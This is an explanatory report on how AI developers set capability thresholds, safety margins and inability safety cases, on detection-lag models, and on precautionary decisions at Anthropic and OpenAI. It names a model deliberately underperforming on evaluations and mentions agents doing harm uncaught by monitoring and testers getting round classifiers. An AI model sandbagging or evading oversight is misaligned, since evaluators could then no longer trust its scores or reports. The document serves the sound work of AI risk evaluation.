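METR later aimed to set an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the next six months, relying partly on the past growth of time horizons, in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Horizons grow 2.8-fold in six months if they double every four months, and 5.3-fold if they double every two and a half. UK AISI's results showed that changing the token budget alone can alter the trend by that much.

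A margin added to an average can also miss a dangerous ability. METR describes two hypothetical agents. The first completes 70 per cent of tasks that take a person 4 to 16 hours but none that take longer, and its horizon is 8.2 hours. The second does worse on short tasks but completes 20 per cent of tasks that take 64 to 256 hours. METR's example of a task that long is finding a flaw in a network and writing a worm that takes over its computers. The second agent's horizon is 2.8 hours, so a developer with an 8-hour threshold and no margin would restrict the first agent and release the second.

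*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies build margins into their thresholds, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. But all twelve companies it assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and without a defined tolerance nobody can check whether a margin is large enough. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches the company's critical capability levels. This works like a margin, though outsiders can't easily tell how large it is.

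### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drafted one for cyber attacks that relies on inability, the claim that a model could not do the harmful thing even with no safeguards in place. The argument runs as follows:

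1. The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides attacks into conventional ones, which it can test for, and novel ones, which it has to watch for after release.
2. For conventional attacks, it lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It tests at least the easiest, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to cause great concern elsewhere. In the template's example, the question is whether the model could raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure.
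3. It chooses proxy tasks, here one set of puzzles about finding security flaws and another about exploiting them. Experiments with people, or expert judgement, establish what score an apprentice would get.
4. It tests the model and shows that the scores stay below the apprentice's.
5. It argues that the evaluators brought out the model's abilities as fully as the risk model requires.
6. It concludes that the model could not give the non-expert that much help, and repeats the argument for the other risk models.

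Every conclusion drawn from the test results depends on the claim about elicitation. If that claim is false, the scores are still accurate, but they no longer show that the model is unable to help. Goemans and colleagues divide the possible failures into too little effort by the evaluators and deliberate underperformance by the model. They assume, without offering evidence, that there are no other important sources of error.

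To support the claim, evaluators can follow published guidelines, fine-tune the model and have independent reviewers read the transcripts. They can also watch public leaderboards for scaffolds that work better than their own.

Goemans and colleagues list objections that these checks don't resolve. Some people have reasons to keep a better scaffold secret. A state may use a private database of security flaws to fine-tune the model more effectively than evaluators can. In both cases, they recommend setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that some unexpected improvement in the real world would still be harmless. The inability argument therefore also needs a safety margin, and nobody has a good way to choose its size.

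The template is still an improvement on a score alone. Someone who doubts the conclusion can point to the claim they reject, and the developer then knows what evidence would address the objection. But the template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities to the claims.

### Repeated testing and detection lag

No test before release can cover scaffolds that don't exist yet. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor new attacks, revise the safety case when circumstances change, and have an emergency plan for taking the model offline. That plan works only while the developer controls access to the model, so Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for a model with public weights may need to account for developments much further in the future.

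Even a developer that does control access finds out some time after the danger begins. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this delay. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that it rises by one unit per time step as AI systems improve. Each level of danger has its own tests, which may or may not detect that a system has reached it. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they have detected a crossing is

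1 − e^(−r(y − y*))

- y is the true level of danger.
- y* is the threshold, which y has already passed.
- r is the sensitivity of the tests.

If sensitivity varies, r(y − y*) becomes the total sensitivity between the threshold and the current level. Bova and colleagues compare strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive, and their results correspond to r of about 2 and 0.5. One step after the threshold is crossed, the strong tests have an 86 per cent chance of having detected the crossing, and the weak ones 39 per cent.

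The table gives the chance that the tests never detect the crossing, and the average lag in time steps when they do. The threshold is at level 5 except in the last row.

| Coverage of the tests | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Even at every level | Almost no chance of missing it; lag 0.5 | Just under 10% missed; lag 1.5 |
| Very thin above level 6 | About 10% missed; lag just under 0.5 | 40% missed; lag 1.27 |
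| Very thin above level 6, with the threshold also above 6 | Over 80% missed; lag about 1 | Over 80% missed; lag about 1 |

The average lag can be misleading on its own. For the weak tests, it falls from 1.5 to 1.27 when coverage gets worse, because the tests now miss crossings they would have detected late, and the average leaves out missed crossings. The chance of missing the crossing altogether is the more useful figure.

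The thin coverage in the lower rows resembles METR's shortage of tasks that the best models can't do. Putting all the effort into very hard tests doesn't solve this. When Bova and colleagues reversed the pattern, so that tests were thin up to level 6 and good above it, the expected lag grew by about one step, and evaluators had little idea beforehand how close capability was to the threshold. They recommend balancing tests near the current level of capability with harder ones.

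The same reasoning can apply to a single model whose scaffolds keep improving. If each time step is three months, a lag of 1.5 steps gives a criminal gang four and a half months with a model that can attack a hospital before the developer discovers that capability.

These numbers only illustrate the model, which puts all dangers on one scale and leaves out false alarms. The model still shows why evaluators should keep extending their tests. But a short lag is useless if the developer ignores the result. Bova and colleagues caution that a company close to a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive, and Goemans and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

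### Precaution without proof

Sometimes evaluators can say only that a model might be dangerous. In September 2024, METR said that it could not confidently set an upper bound on the capabilities of OpenAI's o1 models, the first that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, in the time it had access to them. The models' reasoning and planning looked strong, a little work on the scaffold had raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. These findings suggested that a low score would be weak evidence of low capability. METR was honest that its test was incomplete, but OpenAI still had to decide what to do about the models.

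When Anthropic next faced such a case, its policy did specify what to do. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that it had to apply stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below one. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. Anthropic had shown that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold but, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), had not shown this for Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers said its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried.

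Anthropic applied the protections because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. It said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model didn't need them. It had also planned to introduce them early, partly to get practice before they became essential.

OpenAI made similar decisions that summer, treating ChatGPT agent in July and gpt-5-thinking in August as High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that either could help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without the corresponding safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, recommended the precaution as a model for other developers.

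OpenAI took longer to treat a model as High in cybersecurity. In November 2025, it still judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below that level, and the first model it treated as High came three months later, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had chosen three benchmarks to match three skills that it found in every severe attack it studied: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It regarded doing well on all three as necessary for High capability but not sufficient. OpenAI could therefore argue that a model lacked High capability if it fell short on any one, as GPT-5.2-Codex had on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer make that argument, but passing didn't prove that the model could attack a well-defended target.

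The improvement behind this change was small on some of the tests. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on the hacking puzzles. On the consistency benchmark it scored 90 per cent against its predecessor's 87, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts. Any threshold can separate two models that are almost equally dangerous.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, it concluded that Astra met that threshold. By then Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack escaped the protected environment and ran commands on the underlying computer.

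| Date | Model | Field | What the evidence established |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1 models | Autonomous abilities | Failed bound |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Failed bound |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of the ability |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of the ability |
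| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Failed bound |
| August 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Failed bound |
| September 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Demonstrated ability |

Only the last decision rested on a demonstrated ability. We would expect this if companies follow their own precautionary rules, since a dangerous ability usually becomes hard to rule out before anyone can prove that the model has it. It also means the public can't tell from a label such as "High" whether the developer has seen the dangerous ability or has only run out of tests that the model fails.

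### The costs of too much and too little caution

Stronger safeguards affect people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests and increase the cost of running the model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, though it expected this to affect a very small share of traffic. OpenAI's precautions for Astra were more disruptive. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, limited its most advanced security features to a small group at first, and warned that its checks could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. Restrictions can also achieve little. In June 2026, for example, export controls took two Anthropic models offline over flaws that weaker models could find.

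Too little caution could cost far more than too much. Suppose stronger safeguards cost $100 million in delays and lost business, and would prevent an attack that does $100 billion of damage. They are worth having if the chance of that attack without them is above 0.1 per cent, and evaluators who can't rule out the capability will rarely be confident that the chance is so low. If preventing the attack required stopping development, at a cost of $50 billion, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. This may explain why companies accept weak evidence as a reason to add classifiers but want much stronger evidence before they stop training. A company also pays for the safeguards, while hospitals and their patients would suffer much of the harm from an attack.

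The problem of upper bounds remains even when developers take precautions. A developer that can no longer argue that its model lacks an ability has to argue that attackers can't get past the safeguards, which is also a claim about methods nobody has tried yet. Outside testers found a few potentially effective ways round Anthropic's classifiers, which the company then fixed. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further layers of protection to catch the rest.

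For its own early tests, METR suggested that when a model reaches a level of concern, the developer should often pause and build better evaluations, because the danger may not be real. This is a middle course between carrying on and paying for expensive safeguards. A pause is a small burden if better tests take weeks, but METR recognized that a company under pressure could design the new tests to get the answer it wanted, so it called for independent experts to examine them.

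Better tests may not come quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but the company remained substantially uncertain whether they had crossed the threshold. That uncertainty was enough reason to protect its own models, but the company found it a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to act.

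METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining whether a developer's internal AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The answer would depend on the developer's monitoring as well as the model's ability, so it could be reassuring even if nobody could bound that ability. It wouldn't help a hospital whose attackers have their own copy of the model, because the developer's monitoring wouldn't cover that copy.

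### Declaring the assumptions

Each of these decisions depends on assumptions that the public rarely sees. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers state and defend these assumptions. Developers would publish both the assumptions and their reasons for them, except where this would help attackers, and outside experts would then review the reasons. For the practice network, the developer would have to state that the gang could not build a better scaffold than the evaluators did, and show what it knew about the gang's skills and the scaffolds available to the gang.

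Developers would also have to defend their forecasts. Companies often test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before a dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor, and if the gap between the two is long enough to run a test in. They argue that nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously.

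Under the proposal, regulators could halt development if an evaluation showed that a model was too dangerous, or if the developer couldn't adequately justify the evaluation's assumptions. Developers could still run evaluations without that justification, but they couldn't use the results to argue that a model was safe.

Applied strictly, this would probably stop work on the most advanced models now, because Barnett and Thiergart themselves see no clear way to justify a claim that a model's autonomous abilities have been fully elicited. People who think the risk is already too high will think that is the right result. A regulator unwilling to go that far could still require the declaration, and demand stronger safeguards from developers whose declarations are weak. That would extend Anthropic's 2025 rule to every developer, but outside experts rather than the company would decide whether a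 model is far enough below the threshold.
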